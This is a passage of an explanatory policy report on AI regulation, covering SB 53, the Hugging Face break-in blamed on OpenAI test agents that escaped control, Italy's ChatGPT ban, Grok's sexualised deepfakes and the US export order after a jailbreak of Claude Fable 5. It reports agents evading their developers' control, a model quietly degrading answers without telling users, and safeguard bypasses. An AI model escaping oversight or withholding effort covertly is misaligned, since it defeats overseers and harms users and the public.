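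Making companies liable for breaking their own rules also gives them a reason to write vague ones. Suppose one developer promises to repeat its biological tests after every update and another promises to repeat them "where appropriate". If both skip the tests, only the first has clearly broken the law. SB 53 limits this vagueness by listing ten subjects that every framework must address, but it sets no standard for how well a framework must address them. A developer can also replace an inconvenient promise if it publishes its reasons within 30 days.

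### Whether a changed classifier makes a modified model

SB 53 does not define "substantially modified". Each large developer must describe in its framework how it decides whether a change is large enough to need a new report. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote partly to meet SB 53, allows for further risk assessment after release, drawing on monitoring and incident investigations.

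The wording of the law suggests that a new safety classifier does not by itself require a new report. The law defines a frontier model by the computing power used to train it, and a developer can usually replace a classifier without changing that model. On this reading, Anthropic did not need a new report when it strengthened the classifier on Claude Fable 5 in 2026, but a developer could also remove a classifier without publishing anything.

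The opposite reading is based on the report's purpose. The report must summarise the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, which often depend on a classifier. If the developer removes the classifier, the published summary no longer describes the system people are using. The law also defines an AI model broadly, as "an engineered or machine-based system", which a court might stretch to include classifiers. The first reading fits the text better but, unlike the second, would allow the published summary to become outdated.

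The duty to follow the framework can cover some safeguard changes even if they don't count as modifying the model. Suppose a developer promises in its framework that its safeguards will block at least 95 percent of dangerous biology requests in a standard test, and a new classifier lowers the figure from 97 to 93 percent. The developer has broken its framework, whether or not the model counts as modified. If it had promised only "appropriate safeguards", the same change might not break any rule. The EU's Code of Practice is clearer on this point, because its risk assessments cover safeguards too.

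### Accusations against OpenAI

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. As a precaution, OpenAI had treated the model as High capability in cybersecurity. The group said that OpenAI's framework therefore required safeguards against the model acting contrary to its developers' intentions, and that OpenAI had not put them in place. OpenAI denied any violation, saying that the framework's wording was ambiguous and was meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also work autonomously for long periods. A court may eventually have to settle such a dispute under SB 53, but the developer is the first to interpret its own framework.

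The break-in at Hugging Face exposed another limit of the law. Most of its categories of critical safety incident require a death, an injury or catastrophic damage. One covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control, but it excludes tests designed to provoke that behaviour and applies only if the episode shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A break-in that injures nobody could fall outside all of these categories. In August OpenAI asked California to require monitoring for such incidents during training and testing, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.

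California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation into the incident and also demanded information about OpenAI's other cybersecurity incidents (California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026)). On 16 November he sued the company, alleging that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment (Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026)).

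California's suit against OpenAI rests on older and more general laws. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) describes one claim under the state's Unfair Competition Law and another for public nuisance. According to the complaint, OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Not all of these incidents were cyberattacks.

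Bonta wants a court to make OpenAI introduce monitoring systems and secure testing environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). He is also seeking $2,500 per violation and any profits from the alleged misconduct. Such an order would force OpenAI to make changes, with a judge deciding what a safety agency decides in other industries. OpenAI's spokesperson said the suit singled out one company for a problem that every major laboratory had found, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

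### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, resembles SB 53 but gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident. It also creates a state office to oversee large developers. The first version, which the legislature passed in June 2025, would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Developers would still have judged the risk first, but a court could have examined the release itself instead of only the paperwork. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed this prohibition and brought the law closer to California's.

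Illinois's SB 315 would require annual audits of frontier developers, a requirement that California had dropped. Tech Jacks Solutions, a compliance website, reports that the Illinois House passed the bill 110 to 0 in May 2026, after the Senate had approved it, and that the governor said he would sign it. An auditor can check whether a company ran the tests it promised, which a reader of its published report cannot do. But a hosted model may change many times between annual audits, and an audit against the company's own framework will not reveal that the framework is too weak.

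California may follow. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, predicted in February 2026 that audits could return under the next governor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026).

### Disclosure or approval

Ziosi and twelve colleagues make the most detailed case for California's approach in *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute. They argue that regulating too early may lock in bad policy, while waiting too long leaves the public exposed. In the meantime, they argue, disclosure produces evidence from the companies that know most about the technology, which public bodies then check. They call SB 53 a first step and say California needs better evaluators and fuller information about serious incidents. One of the thirteen writers has since joined Anthropic,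 another has joined the California office that receives the incident reports, and one of the project's advisers has moved to OpenAI.

The argument about evidence is persuasive but limited. An agency that had to approve updates today would need tests for each kind of danger, and the GPT-4o case shows that even the developer may lack the right test. Without good tests, a long review would delay useful updates and catch few bad ones.

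Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* argues that requiring disclosure first and adding binding rules later is too slow. Almost three years passed between the launch of ChatGPT and the signing of SB 53, and Amodei has suggested that very powerful AI could be one or two years away. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that by June 2026 he was asking for mandatory testing.

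The total harm D from a faulty update is roughly the harm per day multiplied by the number of days before someone notices and reverses it. Suppose, for illustration, that a faulty update injures ten people a day, and that p = 0.05 and c = 0.6. Suppose also that the version already in use injures one person a day, which the update would prevent.

| Days before someone reverses a faulty update | D | Injuries that review prevents, on average | Injuries during a 30-day review |
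|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50 | 1.5 | 30 |
| 200 | 2,000 | 60 | 30 |

The GPT-4o update belongs in the first row, because millions of people could see its flattery and OpenAI withdrew it within days. Review before release would have helped little unless it was very quick. A classifier that started letting through requests for help with a pathogen might belong in the second row, because the people who benefited would not complain. The harm could also happen all at once, and then restoring the old version would not help. Review before release is easiest to justify for changes of that kind.

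A law could also require something between publishing a report and waiting for approval. SB 53 lets a developer publish its risk report at the moment of release, which is too late for anyone outside the company to use it to object beforehand. If the law required the report two weeks earlier for changes that loosen a safeguard, outside evaluators could repeat the most important tests before release. The developer would still decide whether to release the update, but it would have to do so knowing what the evaluators had found.

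## ChatGPT in Italy and Grok: changes demanded by national regulators

A government that has no power to approve AI updates can still block a system until the developer changes it. Italy did this to ChatGPT in 2023, using data protection law. In January 2026, Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, after people used it to produce sexualised images of real women and children. All three countries let the chatbots return within about a month, relying mostly on what the companies told them.

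### Italy's order against ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023 a bug let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations. It may also have exposed subscribers' names, email addresses and partial card details. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, began to investigate. On 30 March its president, acting alone, issued an urgent order, which the full board ratified nine days later.

The order relied on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's law on personal data. Liguori and Foco (2023) explain in *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation* that the Garante objected to OpenAI not telling people how it used their data and having no proper legal basis for training models on it. ChatGPT also got facts about people wrong, and OpenAI did not check that users were at least 13, the minimum age in its own terms. Article 58(2)(f) of the GDPR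 lets an authority limit or ban the processing of personal data. The Garante imposed a temporary limit for everyone in Italy, with immediate effect. The law firm Reed Smith complained that the order contained little reasoning.

OpenAI itself took ChatGPT offline in Italy, as Cyprus Mail (2023) reports, because it could hardly run the service without processing its users' data. The Garante had not told internet providers to block access. About 1.8 million Italians had used ChatGPT that month.

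OpenAI's managers met the Garante's board by video on 5 April and offered to cooperate. On 11 April the Garante set nine conditions (Garante Privacy, *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023*, 2023). The table combines the two conditions about objecting to training.

| What OpenAI had to do | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Publish a notice about how it trains models on personal data and what rights people have | 30 April |
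| Show users a link to its privacy notice when they register or first return | 30 April |
| Let people object to the use of their data for training, including people who have never used ChatGPT | 30 April |
| Let people have false information about them corrected, or erased if correction is technically impossible | 30 April |
| Stop citing its contract with users as the legal basis for training on their data | 30 April |
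| Ask users in Italy their age and turn away those who are too young | 30 April |
| Run an information campaign in the main Italian media, with content agreed with the Garante | 15 May |
| Submit a plan for verifying users' ages | 31 May, for use from 30 September |

These conditions concerned notices, forms and the login page, which a company can change in days, and none of them required OpenAI to retrain the model.

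The Garante agreed in advance to suspend its order once OpenAI met the conditions due on 30 April. In practice, this let OpenAI decide that it had complied and reopen the service, which it did on 28 April, four weeks after the shutdown. The Garante's statement that day, reported by ANSA (2023), was based on a note in which OpenAI described its own changes. According to Security Affairs, the Garante had tested the accuracy of ChatGPT's answers before issuing the order, but it does not seem to have tested the new measures before the service returned.

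Some of the measures were modest. OpenAI told the Garante that it was still researching how to correct false statements, and that people could write to it in the meantime. The age check relied on the age users reported. Anyone who entered an age under 13 could not open an account, and those who entered an age from 13 to 17 had to confirm that a parent had agreed.

### What happened after ChatGPT returned

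OpenAI met the April conditions in 17 days, to the Garante's provisional satisfaction. It was less successful with those due after the service reopened. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024) describes a long dispute over the information campaign. On 15 May 2023 OpenAI reported that it had given a newspaper interview, bought space in two newspapers, put up a web page and started work on a video. The Garante objected strongly that OpenAI had not agreed any of this with it beforehand. OpenAI then proposed television and radio messages, which the Garante thought unlikely to reach enough people.

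The age plan went better. In September OpenAI chose an outside company, Yoti, to check users' identity documents or estimate their ages from a photograph. The estimates were off by an average of 1.79 years.

In November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million, about 1.6 percent of its 2023 turnover. Of this, €5.68 million was for failing to carry out the campaign as ordered. Most of the rest was for breaches before the ban, such as the missing notices and the lack of a documented legal basis for training. The Garante also ordered a new six-month campaign.

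OpenAI challenged the decision, and in March 2026 the court of first instance in Rome annulled all of it (Tribunale di Roma, 2026). Under the GDPR, a company based in one EU country deals mainly with that country's data protection authority. The Irish authority had recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as its European base in February 2024, nine months before the fine. The Garante argued that it could still punish breaches that had ended by then. The court held that the Garante should have passed the case to Ireland because it had not yet made a final decision. The judge therefore did not consider whether OpenAI had broken the law.

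The ban was not part of the court case. It had led OpenAI to make a series of changes within a month, whereas the court annulled the fine about 16 months after the Garante imposed it. A regulator that wants a difficult change should probably require it before letting the service return, because its bargaining power drops sharply afterwards.

### How many images Grok produced

Grok answers questions in its own app and has an account on X, the social network that xAI owns. In late December 2025, X introduced a button that let users alter a posted photograph with Grok. People used the button, or replied to Grok's account, to make women in ordinary photographs appear in bikinis or less. The altered images were public, often beneath the woman's own post.

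Several organisations tried to measure the scale. Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok* reports that AI Forensics, a European research group, collected 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok and about 20,000 images that Grok had produced between 25 December and 1 January. The group used AI to classify the images and found that just over half showed people in minimal clothing, most of them women, and about 2 percent showed people who appeared to be 18 or younger.

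The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, took a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images that Grok's account posted over 11 days. It estimated that about 3 million were sexualised and about 23,000 of those appeared to show children. The second estimate is based on only about 100 images in the sample, so the true figure could plausibly be from about 19,000 to 28,000. The New York Times gave a lower total of at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days.

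The totals differ partly because the researchers used different definitions. The researchers also did not establish how many images showed real people without their consent, and some users altered pictures of themselves or of invented characters. Even if only a small fraction of the images were abusive, Grok was producing thousands of abusive images a day.

### Restrictions and blocks

| Date in 2026 | Event |
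|---|---|
| 3 and 8 January | Malaysia's communications regulator sends X formal notices |
| 9 January | X limits image requests to Grok's account to paying subscribers, but the separate app still accepts them from others |
| 10 January | Indonesia blocks Grok |
| 11 January | Malaysia blocks Grok |
| 12 January | Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, opens a formal investigation of X |
| 14 January | X announces that Grok's account will no longer edit photographs of real people to show them in revealing clothing, and adds restrictions by country |
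| 23 January | Malaysia lifts its block |
| 26 January | The European Commission opens formal proceedings against X |
| 1 February | Indonesia lifts its block on conditions |

The first restriction did little to protect the people in the photographs because subscribers could still create unlawful images. British ministers said it turned the creation of these images into a premium service. The January 14 measures applied to subscribers too. X also said it would stop Grok from "undressing" real people in countries where this is illegal, as IT Brief UK's *Ofcom probes X over Grok deepfake sexual imagery risk* (2026) reports.

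Under that last measure, the law of the user's country determines what Grok will do. A parliament can change the product by changing the law, if X interprets the law the same way. In Britain, sharing an intimate image without the person's consent was already illegal, and on 6 February creating or requesting one without consent also became illegal.

Malaysia's regulator had complained that X, in its replies to the regulator's notices, relied mainly on users to report bad images. The regulator lifted its block on Grok after X confirmed that it had added the safeguards the regulator wanted. Indonesia lifted its block after X sent a letter describing its improvements, but officials said they would keep checking and could block Grok again. The Philippines also blocked Grok in mid-January and restored access within about a week, after xAI promised to remove image-manipulation features there.

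### Investigations in Britain and the EU

Ofcom wrote to X on 5 January, demanded an answer by 9 January, and opened an investigation three days after that deadline. It did not restrict Grok. *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes* (Mann, 2026) lists the duties at issue under the Online Safety Act. A platform must take down illegal content swiftly, take steps to prevent users from seeing the worst kinds, and update its risk assessment before making "any significant changes" to the service.

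The duty to update the risk assessment may matter most for later changes to a system. According to Mondaq's *Ofcom's Investigations Into AI Platforms* (2026), Ofcom is examining whether X failed to assess the risk of illegal content before it introduced or modified the Grok feature. The platform first decides whether a change is significant, and a button that lets strangers alter anyone's photograph should clearly qualify. If Ofcom finds a breach, it can require specific changes and impose a fine of up to £18 million or 10 percent of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

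Ofcom (2026) said in February that the Act generally applies to images that users can share with one another on the same service, or that come from a web search. The Act covered Grok's account on X, but Ofcom could not investigate the creation of illegal images in the separate Grok service. There, it could only consider whether xAI kept children away from pornography. The UK's data protection regulator opened an investigation of X and xAI on 3 February, covering both how they developed Grok and how people used it.

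Ofcom welcomed X's new measures but kept the case open. It expected the investigation to take months, because it must first issue a provisional decision and let X respond. In mid-October, nine months after the case began, Ofcom (2026) was still publishing updates on it. The October update also covered X's first quarterly report on how it handles posts that users report as hate or terrorist content. According to Telecompaper's *Ofcom updates on X content monitoring and Grok investigation*, X was reviewing these posts faster, but Ofcom still doubted that it removed illegal material effectively. Regular reports can show that a remedy is weak, but only if the regulator asks about results as well as speed.

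Ofcom has also made demands of the whole industry, not just one company. In September, Ofcom (2026) told platforms they had only weeks left to introduce measures that stop illegal intimate images and deepfakes from spreading.

The European Commission first ordered X to keep its internal documents about Grok until the end of 2026, according to The Decoder's *UK regulator investigates X over Grok AI's role in generating sexualized deepfakes*. The Commission's formal case rests on the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess the risks of important new functions before launching them. The Commission said it could impose interim measures if X did not make meaningful changes.

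### Who checked the new safeguards

| Authority | What it relied on | Published test of the new safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Italy's Garante | A letter from OpenAI, followed by further investigation | None known |
| Malaysia's regulator | X's confirmation, followed by monitoring | None known |
| Indonesia's ministry | A letter from X, followed by monitoring | None known |
| Philippine authorities | A promise from xAI, followed by monitoring | None known |
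| Ofcom | Legally binding requests for information | None known |
| European Commission | Preserved documents and a formal investigation | None known |

Nine Reuters reporters in the United States and Britain tested the Grok chatbot, which the authorities apparently did not do. They uploaded photographs of themselves and one another, fully clothed, and asked Grok to alter them in sexualised or humiliating ways, often adding that the person in the picture had not agreed. Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests from 14 to 16 January, and with 29 of 43 on 27 and 28 January.

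The rate fell from 82 to 67 percent, but the samples were small and the drop may not reflect a real improvement (its 95% interval runs from −3 to +32 points). By then Grok's public account had largely stopped posting such images, so X's measures seem to have worked for public posts but much less well in private conversations. In mid-January, the Guardian also found that the separate app still turned photographs of clothed women into videos of them undressing.

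Malaysia had already lifted its block on Grok when Reuters began its second round of tests, and Indonesia lifted its block four days after that round ended. No reporter tested from either country, so Grok may have behaved better there. A regulator could have checked with just a few volunteers and their own photographs.

### Did the threat of exclusion work?

Regulators who defend blocking point to the sequence of events. Malaysia sent X two notices with little effect. Then two countries blocked Grok, Ofcom opened a case that could end in a ban, and X restricted Grok for everyone within four days of the first block. In Italy, OpenAI produced notices and objection forms within weeks of the regulator's order, after selling subscriptions for two months without them.

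The Italian case is stronger evidence that a regulator caused the changes, because a single regulator had forced ChatGPT offline and OpenAI's changes followed its list of demands. X was under pressure from many sources at once. American senators had asked Apple and Google to remove X from their app stores, and California's Attorney General opened an investigation on the day X announced its main restrictions. Indonesia and Malaysia probably contributed to X's decision, but nobody outside the company can say how much.

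The main objection to blocking a service is that it punishes users who have done nothing wrong. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky first estimated that when Italy blocked ChatGPT, the output of Italian programmers on GitHub, a site for sharing code, fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered. Their later study, which used more data, found that experienced programmers did less routine work but beginners briefly produced more. The four-week ban therefore probably did little economic damage. Blocking X would do far more harm, since millions of people use it to follow news and politics. Musk called British threats to block X censorship, and Ofcom says it is unlikely to seek such blocks routinely because of their effect on free expression.

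A government can have internet providers block a website or an app, but often only the company can switch off one function inside it. Governments therefore threaten to block the whole service to get one feature changed. Users can also evade a block with a virtual private network (VPN), which makes them appear to be in another country. Kreitmeir and Raschky found that Italians used such tools during the ChatGPT ban.

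### One system, different rules by country

A provider can change a hosted system for one country because every request passes through its computers. The provider estimates a user's location from their IP address and can compare it with the country of their phone number, payment card or app store account. A routing rule then applies a stricter classifier, shows an age check or refuses the request, while users everywhere can share the same model weights. When ChatGPT returned to Italy, registered users there saw an extra page asking about their age.

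The ability to make local changes gives small countries more leverage at home and less abroad. Let V be what a company would lose by leaving a country, q the chance that the government really excludes it, and C the cost of the change it demands. A company that cares only about money complies if

q × V > C

Suppose a company would lose $5 million a month if a country excluded it, $1 million if it switched off a feature there, and $50 million if it switched the feature off worldwide. If exclusion is certain, the company will switch the feature off in that country but not worldwide. More than ten such countries would have to act together to get a worldwide change. If the chance of exclusion is only 10 percent, the expected loss is $0.5 million, so the company will not make even the local change.

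This may explain why Indonesia could get written commitments within weeks even though it is a poorer market than Britain. Indonesia had already excluded Grok, so q was 1. Ofcom would have to persuade a court to block X, and an American official had warned of a response if Britain tried. Reputation and the risk of fines also influence companies, so the inequality is only a rough guide.

Changes made in only one country prevent some harms better than others. An age check for Italian users protects Italian children even if no other country has one. Restricting Grok's image edits by the user's location does much less for a woman in London, because someone in a country without a similar law can alter her photograph and post it where her friends will see it. Protecting her requires a restriction on all users, like X's ban on such edits through Grok's public account.

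Training data are also difficult to divide by country. If OpenAI leaves out an Italian's data because she objects to their use, the data are missing from the model that everybody uses. The Garante required most of the objection tools only for people connecting from Italy, but OpenAI offered them across Europe and extended some changes beyond Europe. Other European authorities could have made the same demands under the same law, so a separate Italian version would have saved OpenAI little.

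A developer's home government can act against the company itself, as the United States did with its order against Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Foreign regulators mostly control access to their own markets, and that power is limited within the EU. The Rome court's ruling leaves most GDPR cases against OpenAI to Ireland, although the judge noted that other national authorities may still take provisional measures they consider urgent. Italy could perhaps impose a temporary ban again, but the Irish authority would now make the final decision in most cases.

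## Claude Fable 5: suspended, changed and released again

On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both off for everyone. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a stricter safety classifier. In August and September Anthropic loosened its safeguards, and no order requiring those changes or official approval of them is publicly known.

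Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for the general public, so Anthropic added classifiers that block dangerous requests about hacking and biology. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners in Project Glasswing, a programme in which organisations use the model to find and fix weaknesses in important software.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
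|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models |
| 10–11 June | After criticism, Anthropic agrees to make a hidden safeguard in Fable 5 visible |
| 11 June | Amazon's chief executive tells US officials about a way around Fable 5's safeguards |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department imposes export controls, and Anthropic switches both models off |
| 26 June | The department lets selected organisations use Mythos 5 again |
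| 30 June | The department withdraws the controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns with a new cybersecurity classifier |
| 7 August | Anthropic relaxes the biology classifier |
| 1 September | Anthropic releases Fable 5.1, with fewer false positives in cybersecurity |

### A safeguard that Anthropic changed by itself

The first change came within two days of release, at users' request. Fable 5's system card, the 319-page safety document Anthropic published with the model, disclosed that Fable 5 would give weaker help with advanced AI development without telling the user. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes the anger this caused among AI researchers. Some objected to the restriction, and others to the secrecy.

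Anthropic agreed to end the secrecy late on 10 June, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. It kept the restriction but would now visibly send flagged requests to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model. The changelog in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) records the new description of the safeguard on 11 June.

Anthropic explained that users can probe a visible safeguard for weaknesses, so making one robust takes time (quoted in Willison, 2026). It said a hidden safeguard could be narrower, with very few false positives, and that it could release one sooner. Anthropic called this "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised. Critics could object only because the system card disclosed the hidden limit, since a user who received a slightly worse answer would have had little reason to suspect a safeguard.

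### The order of 12 June

Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors and sells access to its models. While testing Fable 5, Amazon's researchers found a jailbreak, a way of prompting the model that got past some of its cybersecurity safeguards, and told Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned the finding to White House officials on 11 June, during a call about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy did so the same day, adding that the hacking abilities of all the leading models worried him, not only Anthropic's. At least five other companies contacted officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

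The next day Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, sent Anthropic a letter, which arrived at 5:21 p.m. in Washington. Its main requirement was that Anthropic obtain a licence, "until further notice", before letting any foreign person anywhere in the world use either model, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprinted Bloomberg report. Breaking the order could bring criminal and civil penalties. Lutnick did not explain why the restriction was necessary. Both models were offline by about 10 p.m.

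National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known use of US export controls against a specific frontier model. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the letter's two legal grounds. The first is a power to place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second lets the department tell a company that it needs a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

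Both grounds were open to challenge. People who use a hosted model never obtain the software, and the Commerce Department had treated this kind of remote access as something other than an export in advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014. Congress was also considering a bill to bring remote access under export controls, which suggests the bill's sponsors thought the department lacked that power. Mayer Brown adds that nobody had previously used the rule on military intelligence to justify a licence requirement for every foreign person in the world.

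No court has ruled on these objections. The Next Web (2026) reports that Legion LegalTech, an American company that used Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, sued the government on 23 June and asked a judge to set the order aside. Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented Legion, says in its notice *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* that the company dropped the case once access returned.

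The order also fitted the reported danger poorly. A bypass works as well for an American criminal as for a foreign one, yet the letter did not bar Anthropic from serving Americans. The best defence of the order is that officials wanted to act within hours and had no law written for withdrawing an unsafe AI model, so they used the law that was available.

Speed also meant less review inside the government. Jeffrey Kessler, head of the department's export-control bureau, told Congress in July that no other agency had formally reviewed the order, according to S&P Global (2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments take part when a company applies for a licence, but the bureau can impose a licence requirement by letter without their agreement. Kessler said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. Asked whether his bureau had made that evaluation, he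 pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the Commerce Department that tests frontier models.

### Why everyone lost access

Under US export rules, giving controlled technology to a foreign national counts as exporting it to that person's country, even if it happens inside the United States. Lawyers call this a deemed export. Lutnick's letter applied the rule to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, so Anthropic needed a licence to give access to a French customer in Paris, a French student in Boston or its own French engineers.

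Checking users' locations, as X did for Grok, would not have been enough, because an internet address does not show a person's nationality. Anthropic had never needed to know its users' nationalities and had no reliable way to check them immediately. It could have asked users to declare their citizenship, but a false answer might have put the company in breach of the order.

Business customers made the problem harder because they may build Fable 5 into a tool that hundreds of their employees use, or into a product for their own customers. Anthropic sees the requests but may not know who typed them. To comply, it would have had to rely on each company to check every user. With the order already in force, Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had to disable both models for all customers. Its other models stayed available.

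Switching the models off reduced h, the daily harm from the fault, to zero, but it also raised b, the benefit lost each day, to its maximum. Nobody could use Fable 5 for 18 full days, and those who lost access included people who used it to protect computer systems.

### Two accounts of the bypass

Anthropic and the government disagreed about how serious the bypass was and about what had happened on the day of the order.

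| Question | Anthropic and people close to it | The government and people close to it |
|---|---|---|
| How serious was the bypass? | It was narrow, and weaker models could do the same work without one | It opened up a cyberweapon, so it was serious by definition |
| Did Anthropic refuse to act? | No. It received no details, only a demand to take the models down within 90 minutes | Yes. Officials asked it to fix the fault or withdraw the model, and it declined |
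| Had officials accepted the release? | Anthropic told them about it several times and they did not object | They had made clear that it would be a test case for the president's new order on AI |
| Why only Anthropic? | Every developer's safeguards have narrow weaknesses | No other model had passed the level of danger that Mythos set |

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, gave the fullest official account. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), he wrote that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had put keeping the product online ahead of safety. IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* reports that an unnamed White House official told Politico the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness'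 triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official blamed the controls on the company's "recklessness", while a source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to fix anything.

The two sides also disagree about the timing. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early on Friday trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source said the government called at 1 p.m. with the 90-minute deadline. Both sides may be describing the same conversations differently, since a company that argues a fault is minor can seem to be refusing to fix it.

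Officials may also have had a motive other than the bypass. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reports a suspicion that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. That suspicion would explain an order about foreign nationals much better than the bypass does. Anthropic replied that the White House had not raised Chinese access when they discussed Fable 5.

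Anthropic supplied most of the public evidence on the technical question. Its first statement described a few minor, known vulnerabilities. Its 30 June post added that in one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models, and many less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tested on the exploit task could write the code, including its own small model Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7.

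Anthropic is the only source for this comparison, and the post does not give the number of attempts each model needed or the amount of help it had. Anthropic is also the only source for its claim that the bypass exposed no ability unique to Mythos. Its description of Amazon's report has some outside support. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, read the report, though it was Anthropic that showed it to her. She told Axios that the government's reaction seemed "way out of line" with the report. She said the researchers had asked the sort of questions that people defending a system would ask.

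The officials gave no technical details that an outsider could check. Their strongest argument is that anyone who can get past a safeguard once may be able to do so again for something worse, and Anthropic itself had called the model behind Fable 5's safeguards too dangerous for general release. This argument does not depend on the particular vulnerabilities that Amazon found. Anthropic answered that this bypass worked only for a narrow kind of request, and that the company, outside specialists and the US and British governments had found none that worked broadly in thousands of hours of testing.

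Anthropic therefore judged the bypass by what it had produced, while officials judged it by what it might lead to. Anthropic's test can miss a danger that nobody has demonstrated yet. The officials' test would be very hard for any developer to pass, because every current model probably has some bypass. Anthropic argued that applying that test to everyone would stop new releases across the industry. That is probably right if any bypass is enough for a withdrawal, but the officials limited the test to models as capable as Mythos.

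### The new classifier

Before the order, Anthropic had maintained that Fable 5's safeguards worked as intended, but it changed them during the suspension by training a new classifier to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report. When the classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 notifies the user and passes the request to Opus 4.8.

Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless. It calls these requests the safety margin. A request that gets through using a bypass may still fall inside this margin, in which case the user gains little. A wide margin protects against mistakes and bypasses but blocks more ordinary work. Anthropic had already made the margin wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Fortune (2026) reports that Andrej Karpathy, a researcher who had joined the company a month earlier, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

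The new classifier blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases, according to Anthropic. In the rest, the company says, the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. But the classifier also produces more false positives in routine programming and debugging, and Anthropic did not say how many more.

An attacker who can keep trying may get past a classifier that blocks 99 percent of attempts. If each attempt had an independent 1 percent chance of getting through, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. In practice attempts are not independent, and Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days partly to detect people who probe the safeguards. The 99 percent figure also applies to only one technique, so it is little evidence of how the classifier would do against an unreported one.

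CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers "agree that they are extraordinarily strong". Anthropic's summary comes without test results, and the company has an obvious interest in how it is worded. If it is accurate, it is awkward for the Commerce Department, which restricted Fable 5 because of its old safeguards and whose own testers apparently then praised them.

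### What Fable 5's return required

In his letter of 12 June, Lutnick told Anthropic only how to apply for a licence, not what to fix. By contrast, an airworthiness directive specifies which software airlines must install, and Italy's data protection authority gave OpenAI a list of conditions with dates. Anthropic could release the model again either by obtaining licences or by persuading the department to withdraw the requirement.

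Anthropic's technical staff flew to Washington that weekend. Herrera and Nolan cite press reports that officials wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many security experts say no developer knows how to build. By 16 June the talks had ended without agreement. Two days later, Politico reported that the two sides were working on a way to restore access and on a joint method for judging how dangerous future bypasses were. The joint method offered a way to resolve the dispute, because the two sides could assess the danger of each bypass instead of requiring safeguards that prevented them all.

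Mythos 5, the model with fewer safeguards, was released again first. On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain "trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. The partners were American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. Because the government knew who they were, it could depend less on the model's safeguards. The exemption did not cover Fable 5, whose users the government did not know.

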